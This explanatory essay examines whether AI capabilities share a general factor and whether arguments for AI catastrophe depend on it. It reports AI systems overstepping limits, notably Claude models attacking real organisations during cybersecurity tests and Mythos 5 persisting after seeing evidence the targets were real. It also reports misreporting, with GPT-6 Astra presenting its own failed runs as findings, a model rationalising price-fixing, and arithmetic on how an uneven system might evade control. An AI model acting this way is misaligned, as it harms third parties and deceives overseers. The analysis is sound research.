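Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the general factor in AI. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. The abilities still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers pay to improve them all.

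There are precedents for abilities rising separately and for abilities rising together. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, couldn't do anything else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of text from the web, but soon outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks.

The difference matters most for safety when a skill is dangerous and nobody wants to pay to develop it. In the deep world, that skill improves whenever a developer improves anything else, while in the contingent world it could stay poor even as every published benchmark score goes up.

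Correlations between benchmark scores can't show whether models have one general ability or separate skills that improve with the same budget. Suppose five skills are unrelated, but companies with bigger budgets spend more on all of them. A model's score on each skill is *B* + *e*, where *B* is the effect of the company's budget and *e* is luck or effort specific to that skill. Let *B* have a variance of 3 across models, and let each *e* be independent with a variance of 1. Every score then has a variance of 3 + 1 = 4. Any two scores share only *B*, so their covariance is 3 and their correlation is 3/4, or 0.75. With five skills, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.75)/5, or 80%, of the variation.

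That is close to the real figures, even though no skill in the example helps with any other. All the numbers would be the same if *B* stood for general ability instead of budget.

A fall in the first component's share would be just as ambiguous. If the leading companies started spending similar amounts, the variance of *B* might drop from 3 to 1. The correlations would then fall to 0.5 and the share to 60%, even though nobody had specialised. In the deep world, both would also fall if the leading models became more equal in general ability. So even with data on many more models, the decline that Krakauer reports wouldn't settle the matter.

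Epoch AI examined the second component, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and filled the gaps with estimates from similar results. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and every benchmark that contributed much to it had a positive weight. The second was only just larger than chance would produce. Models scored higher on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness", and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

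Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and its models at the time weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. If one ability governed everything, this focus should have improved both. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, which seems right given how weak the component is. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it in a deep world. But data for one industry could also improve a model's performance in others. The truth may well lie between the two, with some skills helping each other a lot and others hardly at all.

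### A single scale for capability

The strong correlations encouraged Epoch AI to combine benchmark scores into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α = 1, a model one unit better scores 73%, and a model two units better scores 88%. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests.

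The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. A specialised model can score low on the index and still excel in its own field, so there are also separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ score and warns that the index may overestimate models optimised for particular benchmarks.

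*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a ten-point difference on the index, unlike a ten-degree difference on a thermometer, doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of what is being measured. The index treats going from 50% to 73% on a test as the same improvement as going from 73% to 88%, but only because Epoch AI chose that S-shaped curve. Another curve could fit the scores equally well and space the models differently. Benchmark designers also aim their tests at current models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

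This objection does more damage to claims about how fast AI is improving than to the claim that skills rise together. If one model beats another on most tests, it does so on any scale, and rank correlations use only the order. But whether the models Kearns analyzed seem to have one main ability or two depends partly on how the analyst spaces the scores. In the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. When Kearns stretched out the differences near the top and bottom of the scale, two factors of similar size appeared instead, accounting for 41% and 37%. Adding model size to the analysis barely changed these two factors.

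### Which tests and which training data

A general factor also depends on which tests researchers include. Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable and widely used. These criteria are sensible, but they favour skills that developers have reason to pay for, which are the ones that would rise together in a contingent world.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models tests adapted from the ones neuropsychologists give to patients. The models' combined score on three such tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But on a version of one test in which the models had to complete a pattern of shapes in an image, the correlation with that average was only 0.09. With so few models, the low figure could easily be chance, though it shows how a set of similar tests could miss an ability that doesn't rise with the others.

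Training data could also create the correlations. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which contain law, recipes and computer code. A company that collects more of the internet gets more of all three. This explanation is close to Thomson's theory, with documents in place of bonds. Tests would correlate because they draw on the same material, even without a general ability.

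### An experiment to separate the two worlds

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark for an unusual skill, making sure that models haven't seen the questions, and checking whether the scores follow the general component. In a contingent world they shouldn't, because nobody has paid to train models in that skill. But outsiders don't know what companies have trained their models on, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual for a model.

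It would be better to intervene, which is easier for AI researchers than for psychologists because they can copy the model they are testing. They could make three copies of a model whose training data they know, then train one further on chemistry, another on contract law, and the third on the same amount of miscellaneous text. The third copy is a control, because almost any extra training might make a model better at following instructions or presenting its answers. Researchers would then test all three in chemistry, law and several subjects that appeared in none of the extra training.

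In a deep world, the chemistry and law copies would each beat the third copy at both subjects. In a contingent world, each would improve only in its own subject. If the result was somewhere in between, the researchers could repeat the experiment with more skills and measure how much training in each skill improves the others. They would also need to test models of several sizes, because skills that are separate in small models might be combined in larger ones.

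## How uneven are current models, and will it last?

Correlations between benchmarks show how AI models differ from one another, not how they differ from people, which is what "jagged" refers to. Suppose three models score 0, 1 and 2 in mathematics and −3, −2 and −1 in visual puzzles, measured in standard deviations from the human average. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so a single factor accounts for all the variation among the models. But compared with people, each model is three standard deviations better at mathematics than at puzzles.

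Correlations can also miss an ability. The ADeLe team, which developed a method for profiling AI models, points out that if every model in a sample has an ability, or every model lacks it, that ability explains none of the differences between them and factor analysis won't find it. The team also thinks that models can't both be jagged and have only one to three underlying abilities. The example of the three models suggests that both can be true, but it also shows that researchers have to measure unevenness separately.

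### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues start by comparing a model with people on each task. They subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. They cap the result at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score doesn't swamp the others. The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of these results:

*J* = √[((*z*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*z*ₙ − *m*)²)/*n*],

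where *z*₁ to *z*ₙ are the results on *n* tasks and *m* is their average. If a model is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them, *J* is zero.

The worked example uses two tests: AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with a maximum score of 15, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids. On AIME, the human average is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which puts it 1.02 standard deviations below. The average of 1.99 and −1.02 is 0.49, and each lies about 1.5 away from it, so *J* is about 1.5. Gemini 3 Pro's results were 2.29 and 0.47, for a *J* of 0.91. The newer model was better at both tests and also more even, because it had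 improved more at the puzzles.

Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and it can't show whether models in general are becoming smoother. With two tasks, *J* is half the gap between the results, and a different pair of tasks might have shown the gap widening. The human baselines also differ, since Morris and colleagues describe the one for AIME as expert performance, while the one for the puzzles is a human average. Most adults would probably score close to zero on AIME. Against that baseline, both models would reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and *J* would be about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one.

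The tests also have maximum scores. A model with perfect marks on both would score 2.50 and 1.57, giving a *J* of 0.47, even though neither test could reveal any weakness in it.

### Profiles with ten domains and eighteen abilities

The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues can also be read as a profile, since a model can earn up to 10 points in each domain for matching a well-educated adult.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
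|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Progress between the two models was uneven. The reasoning score rose by seven points, while the scores for speed and both kinds of long-term memory didn't change. The total more than doubled, but the standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 points to 3.1. This profile reveals weaknesses better than strengths, because a model that reaches the adult standard in mathematics gets 10 points no matter how far it exceeds that standard.

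The ADeLe method rates tasks as well as models. Experts wrote 18 scales, each rating how much a question demands of one ability, such as attention, comprehension or knowledge of a particular science. A model's level on each ability is based on how often it succeeds at each level of demand. A model that almost always succeeds at level 2 and almost never at level 5, for example, would have a level somewhere in between. These levels don't shift when new models come out, unlike scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI estimates from whichever models and benchmarks it has.

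The team can predict whether a model will answer a question correctly by matching the model's profile to the question's demands. They tested this with 15 models on tasks they had held back. When they compared a question a model got right with one it got wrong, the predicted chance of success was higher for the one it got right between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. So someone who rejects the idea of a general ability can still make useful predictions about new tasks. The most advanced model in the test was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and the team have called for new versions of the method to keep up with later systems.

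The team also compared what 14 benchmarks measure with what their designers say they measure. Nine got a validity score of 0%. A profile of a model's abilities based on benchmark names could therefore be badly wrong.

### Task length in different domains

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months, but its tasks were all in software engineering or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. The trends there were similar overall, though the data were noisier.

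In preliminary results, the time horizon for operating a computer was about 100 times shorter than for most other domains. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that horizons range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It also warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in a day. The fairer comparison is with a new hire or a remote contractor who knows little about the organisation.

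### Strengths and weaknesses in late 2026

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof came via Anthropic's model Claude in November 2026 and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already scored 97.6% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles on which Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored well below the human average.

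Many well-known examples of AI failure are now out of date. Apple researchers added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems, but they tested models from 2024, so their results are of little use for judging models that can do research mathematics. In 2025 a Gemini model that was trying to sell merchandise online reported bugs in the web shop when it was actually clicking in the wrong places. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, up from 65.7% for an earlier model. In six months, the best models also went from struggling to win at all in Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that requires accurate clicking, to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty they still win only about 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top players.

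Ordinary office work has proved harder than these results might suggest. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

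*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its staff. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

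Epoch AI tested six models again in November, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the staff standard on any task, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a top score on the index doesn't mean that a model can do this work to a professional standard.

"None on any task" slightly understates what models can do, because Epoch AI had already dropped a simple charting task, now partly automated, that Fable 5.1 could usually do on the first attempt. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models master them, models will always seem to fail at nearly everything that remains.

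Other tests of paid work show similar results. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare AI work with a professional's on freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the test came out. Another test required models to complete long projects using thousands of scattered emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Fable 5 met every criterion on 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

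All-or-nothing scores like this can make a weakness look deeper than it is. Suppose each task has 20 independent criteria and a model meets each one 84% of the time. It will meet all 20 on about 3% of tasks. If it improves to 97% on each criterion, it will meet all 20 on about 54% of tasks. A model can therefore be fairly close to doing a job long before it can do the job unsupervised, and the last part of the improvement may look sudden.

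### Toner's reasons to expect lasting unevenness

In her 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives four reasons why models may remain uneven.

**Some results are hard to check.** Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding successful attempts, so it works best when success is easy to recognise. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but it can't tell straight away whether a business strategy will pay off or whether a family has picked the right combination of summer camps. This fits well with the late-2026 results, in which models have made enormous progress in mathematics but still struggle to design informative experiments.

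**Some context is hard to write down.** A programmer can give a model an entire codebase as text. Toner contrasts this with the job of a colleague who manages CSET's finances through several awkward university systems. The colleague has to know which instructions are out of date, whom to ask for an exception, and whether to email or phone them. The scattered-files test suggests that models do poorly even with written context if it is spread over enough documents.

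**Some settings have adversaries.** A scientist who uses AI in the lab generally doesn't have to worry about anyone trying to trick it. But a model that reads public web pages may come across hidden instructions from an attacker, and a military system faces an enemy that wants it to fail. A model could therefore be much less reliable at one task than at another that needs the same skill.

**Some work is physical.** Robots can already mix and test certain materials, but Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts in a workshop, finds out why they don't work and tries again. Even jobs that look purely mental can depend on physical experience. An event planner can do a lot online but may need to walk round the venue.

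Toner argues that AI will overcome these obstacles at different times, and that the order matters because it affects who gains power and who can respond.

### Could automated research fill the gaps?

The opposing view is that unevenness is temporary, because once AI can do AI research, it can work on its own weaknesses until none are left. Toner's clearest example of this view is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright secondary school pupil, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. Morris and colleagues expect models to stay uneven, but they concede that a sufficiently advanced system might be able to teach itself whatever it lacked.

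Even if research by AI does remove the gaps, AI would have to become good at research before it became good at everything else. Models would therefore be very uneven for a period, though it could be short.

Research could help with some gaps more than others. Better long-term memory might help with many jobs, because a model that remembered last month's mistakes could pick up the unwritten context that employees learn over time. That may be the strongest argument for expecting the gaps to close, since one advance would address a weakness behind many others. Adversarial settings are harder, because attackers can use better AI too. More researchers, human or artificial, can't find out today whether a five-year business plan will succeed, although they might find ways to learn more from old plans.

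Broader training can also fill the gaps, without AI taking over AI research. GPT-5 scored six points in auditory processing and four in visual processing, where GPT-4 scored zero in both. But in what Epoch AI calls a contingent world, where developers have to pay for each skill separately, gaps that nobody will pay to fill could last a very long time.

Predictions that a particular weakness will last have often been wrong, as the puzzles and the misplaced clicks show. It has been much more reliable to predict that models will have some surprising weakness, and this will probably remain true for some time, for the reasons Toner gives. But those reasons explain why some tasks are harder than others, and don't imply a limit on how good models can become at the hard ones.

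### Unevenness above human level

A model can stay just as uneven while its weakest ability rises to the human average. Suppose it scores −1, 0, 1 and 2 on four skills, again in human standard deviations, which gives a jaggedness index of 1.12. If a later version gains one standard deviation on every skill, it scores 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its index is still 1.12, but it is now at least as good as the average person at all four skills.

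If the next version gains two more, the scores become 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the real spread stays the same. But Morris and colleagues' cap would reduce them to 2, 3, 3 and 3, and the index would fall to 0.43. Once models are far above people, a falling index could just mean that more scores have reached the cap.

This is why Toner can expect unevenness to last and still think AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the study that introduced the term "jagged" for AI, has called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

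METR's time horizons can behave the same way. Suppose a model can handle 90-minute programming tasks but only 54-second computer-use tasks, and both horizons double every seven months. After seven doublings, or about four years, it can handle computer-use tasks that take nearly two hours, which covers a lot of office work. Its programming horizon is then 192 hours, still 100 times as long.

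## Do the arguments for AI catastrophe need general intelligence?

Three arguments motivate much of alignment research. The instrumental convergence argument is that agents with almost any goal have reasons to seek power. The intelligence-explosion argument is that AI will improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people. Joseph Carlsmith's argument is a chain of six claims that ends with people permanently losing control of their future. All three come from writing about machines more intelligent than people, but many of their premises require much less intelligence.

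### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems would tend to protect themselves from harm, resist changes to their goals and acquire resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom broadened this argument, proposing that some means are useful for so many ends that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

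The argument has four premises:

1. The system has a goal, and it chooses actions by predicting how well they will serve that goal.
2. Having more resources and staying switched on would help with most goals.
3. The system understands its situation well enough to see this.
4. Nothing else it cares about, and no practical obstacle, outweighs the benefit.

If all four premises are true, the system will try to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Having one set of goals is the only one of the five senses of "general" that clearly appears in the premises, and those goals only have to last as long as the plan. Premise 3 requires some knowledge of people, computers and off switches. AlphaGo plans very well but fails this premise because it models only the board. A system could satisfy all four premises and still be very bad at chemistry, drawing or law.

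AI systems may learn to acquire resources even without much planning. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek, and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. The agents had hardly any other skills, but they learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place, because whoever controlled these objects tended to win. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses this as an early example of resource acquisition, though he adds that it isn't clear how much the agents were planning.

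Premise 4 is the most doubtful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone making the argument for catastrophe has to show that AI agents would lack such scruples.

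Carlsmith answers that people's restraint depends partly on how hard power is to get. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. We often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know its goals, so the thesis may not predict much. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Ability therefore matters to premise 4 after all, because it makes power easier to get, but it has to be ability at whatever brings power.

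Thorstad also doubts that developers would build agents with such dangerous goals. Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can test its drugs. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, it refused and gave the correct moral reasons. Carlsmith had already argued that the hard part is getting a system to pursue what we want, not to understand it. Anthropic reported a case in 2026 that supports him. In a business test, its model Claude Fable 5 found justifications for fixing prices, although it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical. Price-fixing is much less harmful than giving everyone tumours, but the case shows that a model's answer to a moral question is weak evidence about what the model will do.

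### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", by which he meant a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
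3. Soon after that there will be AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He adds that a disaster or a decision to stop could prevent any of them. He acknowledges that the argument assumes intelligence exists and that we can compare it between systems. This assumes intelligence is "general" in the sense of being one underlying ability. Without such an ability, "more intelligent than" has no clear meaning in steps 2 and 3.

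But Good's reasoning depends on only one intellectual activity, designing machines, so we can restate it:

1. AI will become better than people at AI research.
2. An AI that is better at AI research can build a successor that is better still, and so on for many generations.
3. An AI that is good enough at AI research can build systems with whatever other skills it wants them to have.

The first two premises require strength in only one field. In Epoch AI's "deep" world, where one ability governs all skills, the third premise follows almost automatically. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, so the explosion could produce AIs that are superb at AI research but still poor at persuasion.

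The restatement also avoids a problem with Chalmers's evidence. He supports step 3 by arguing that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. This is a good objection to an argument about intelligence, but it doesn't apply to one about design ability. Even so, the evidence is still a single case from the beginning of computing, when plenty of easy discoveries were left.

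Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea, and most of his criticism concerns growth. Bostrom's model of an explosion helps to show what is at stake:

rate of improvement = research effort / difficulty of improvement.

Suppose research effort is proportional to the system's ability, *I*. If the difficulty of further improvement stays the same, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*, and ability grows exponentially. If the difficulty falls as 1/*I*, the rate is proportional to *I*², and ability goes to infinity in a finite time. If the difficulty rises in proportion to *I*, the rate is constant, and ability grows linearly. The same calculation applies whether *I* is general intelligence or only skill at AI research.

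Thorstad expects the difficulty to rise, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in computer chips fell by a factor of 18. A defender can reply that chips still improved exponentially over that period because companies kept adding researchers and money, and that AI researchers are much easier to add than human ones. But copies of an AI need chips and electricity, and Thorstad argues that such physical limits will also slow progress. Chalmers accepts that these limits exist but thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near them.

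Thorstad's point about bottlenecks becomes stronger if abilities are separate. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work of AI research 100 times as fast as people, and the remaining tenth still goes at human speed. Research as a whole then goes about 9.2 times as fast (1/(0.1 + 0.9/100)). Even if the nine-tenths took no time, research would go only 10 times as fast. A single ability that improved every part of the work would remove the bottleneck, but models with uneven abilities could leave it in place for years. Judgement, a weak point in Epoch AI's tests of office work, could be one such bottleneck. Still, at 9.2 times the speed, a decade of research would take about 13 months.

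I find Thorstad's argument about returns to computing power less convincing. He cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But the chess scale is logarithmic: every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to find a measure that grows exponentially, and METR's steadily doubling time horizons are a reasonable candidate. He is more convincing when he asks how these gains relate to intelligence. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, and it is hard to say what that would mean.

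His remaining objection is about the burden of proof. Fast growth often levels off, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that the human population would become infinite by 2026. This counts heavily against Bostrom's prediction that superintelligence will probably arrive within months or years, and perhaps hours, but much less against a burst of faster research that later levels off. That milder prediction needs only research ability, but gives less reason to expect one system to leave all its rivals behind before anyone can react.

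### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and chose not to rely on an intelligence explosion. Each of his premises is about the period up to 2070 and assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Where "general" enters |
|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build systems that beat the best people at some tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand what power would do for them | Nowhere, in the sense of one ability. A few skills are enough, together with planning and awareness |
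| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | Breadth and fast learning help, because they make one system useful for many jobs |
| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that sometimes do but look attractive to use | Propensities that carry over. The premise is false if good behaviour reliably extends from training to use |
| 4. Some of them will seek power and do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion in total | Nowhere new. This depends on instrumental convergence |
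| 5. This will grow until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | Breadth, in one system or spread over many |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe | Nowhere. This is a judgement about value |

Carlsmith put the probability of all six premises at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later. He says premise 1 doesn't require AGI, and he allows the "system" to consist of many smaller ones and to have objectives that vary with circumstances. The opening premise of 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* doesn't rely on AGI either, but it concerns systems with long-term goals. Carlsmith treats such goals as more dangerous but not essential.

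Premise 3 is closely related to the claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment, and it is more about how a system tends to behave than what it can do. It becomes more plausible if a system's good behaviour in one domain is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

Carlsmith thinks that an AI that was good at one kind of science but bad at hacking, persuasion and military strategy would be much less dangerous than a more general one, and about as useful for curing cancer. The danger also depends on whether a system uses its strengths to seek power. An AI that was excellent at hacking but tried to gain influence through mediocre journalism wouldn't be much of a threat. But he warns that a specialised AI could still design a virus or swing an election.

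Thorstad approves of arguments that don't need an intelligence explosion, but points out that their later steps need more support. Bostrom's superintelligence was so powerful that he didn't have to explain how it would win. Carlsmith relies on more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money and influencing people, and has to show that these could disempower everyone for good. That is very hard to show, and Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall short of an existential catastrophe. Giving up general intelligence therefore makes premise 1 easier to believe but premise 5 harder. However, premise 5 could also be true if people gradually lost influence to many systems, rather than suddenly to one.

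### Is an uneven system safer?

Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system "arguably" poses less risk of escaping human control than a smooth one, because it would need people to do what it can't. They offer no data for this claim and call for research on it.

Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose a plan has five steps, each of which needs a different skill. The system succeeds 99% of the time at four of them and 20% of the time at the fifth. If the steps are independent, the plan succeeds with probability

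0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.2 ≈ 0.19.

A smooth system with the same average would succeed at each step 83.2% of the time and at the whole plan about 40% of the time, twice as often as the uneven system. Perfecting the uneven system's first four skills would only raise its chances from 19% to 20%.

However, the calculation assumes that the system works alone, has no other plan and gets one attempt.

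The system might not work alone. Morris and colleagues point out that tools such as search engines and code generators can change a model's profile substantially. A system with money could hire someone for the fifth step, and a persuasive one could talk someone into doing it for free. It could also pass the step to another model. Carlsmith describes a company that automates its chief executive's job with several limited systems: one proposes plans, another predicts their profits, a third checks that they are legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. Together they do a strategist's job, although none of them is a strategist. If a helper succeeds at the fifth step 90% of the time, the whole plan succeeds 86% of the time. Human helpers are a risk to the system because they may realise what is going on and report it.

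There may also be a plan that avoids the weak skill. A plan that needs only three of the strong skills would succeed 97% of the time, and a system that could identify its own weaknesses would have good reason to choose it.

Retrying helps as well. With ten attempts at the fifth step, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and the plan's chance of success is again about 86%. But suppose each failure has a 50% chance of alerting someone who then shuts the system down. Even with unlimited attempts, the system's chance of getting through the fifth step would be only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one in three, and its chance of completing the plan would be 32%.

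So Morris and colleagues are right about a system that is isolated and closely watched. Outside those conditions, a weakness offers much less protection and may disappear with little warning. An update that raised the fifth skill from 20% to 90% would raise the plan's chance of success from 19% to 86%, even if the system's other skills hadn't improved.

### Misuse and accidents

A person who misuses AI can supply the skills it lacks. For example, a criminal might succeed 90% of the time at each of four steps of a plan but only 5% of the time at the fifth, which is technical. Alone, the criminal would complete the plan about 3% of the time. With an AI that succeeds at the technical step 95% of the time, this rises to 62%, even if the AI is useless at the other four.

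Criminals already use AI to help carry out crimes. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted over the following months in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

Great skill without common sense can be enough to cause an accident, even without a malicious person or a plan to gain power. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem". Several incidents in 2026 look like examples, although their details make this less clear.

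In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told to find a secret in a fictional target and that they had no internet access. A configuration mistake had given them access, and they attacked real systems. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work. One model realised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Another eventually worked out that it was on the real internet and stopped, though it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode.

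The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic first described the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) in July, it thought the models had simply been mistaken. By September it had concluded that they had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual pieces of the evidence without the earlier context. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the original model had been told that it was offline. But when Anthropic also edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm and still mostly attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

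This suggests that poor judgement was only part of the problem. If Mythos 5 had simply been bad at telling real systems from simulated ones, better training in that skill might have been enough. But it seems to have had much of the skill and not used it when the answer would have got in the way of the task. A capability profile wouldn't reveal that propensity. The configuration mistake wasn't the whole explanation either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the same model took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose.

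Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after stating that the setting was simulated, which this time was true, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

The incidents only slightly support Carlsmith's argument. His list of power-seeking behaviour includes hacking and breaking out of a contained environment, but the models had been assigned to hack, and Anthropic found no sign that they had hidden what they did, worked with other agents or had any goal beyond completing the exercise. They still harmed real organisations, through one strong skill and excessive persistence in trying to finish the task.

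## Do theories of ideal agents apply to uneven systems?

Some alignment researchers study idealised agents instead of real models. An ideal agent has a precisely defined goal and always picks the action that serves it best, so researchers can prove theorems about it. The theorems hold for anything that meets their assumptions, whether or not general intelligence is a coherent category. Most people care about the theorems because real AI systems may come to resemble the ideal agent as they improve, but it is harder to show that they will.

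### One score for every agent

Legg and Hutter express their definition of intelligence as a formula. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ. *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

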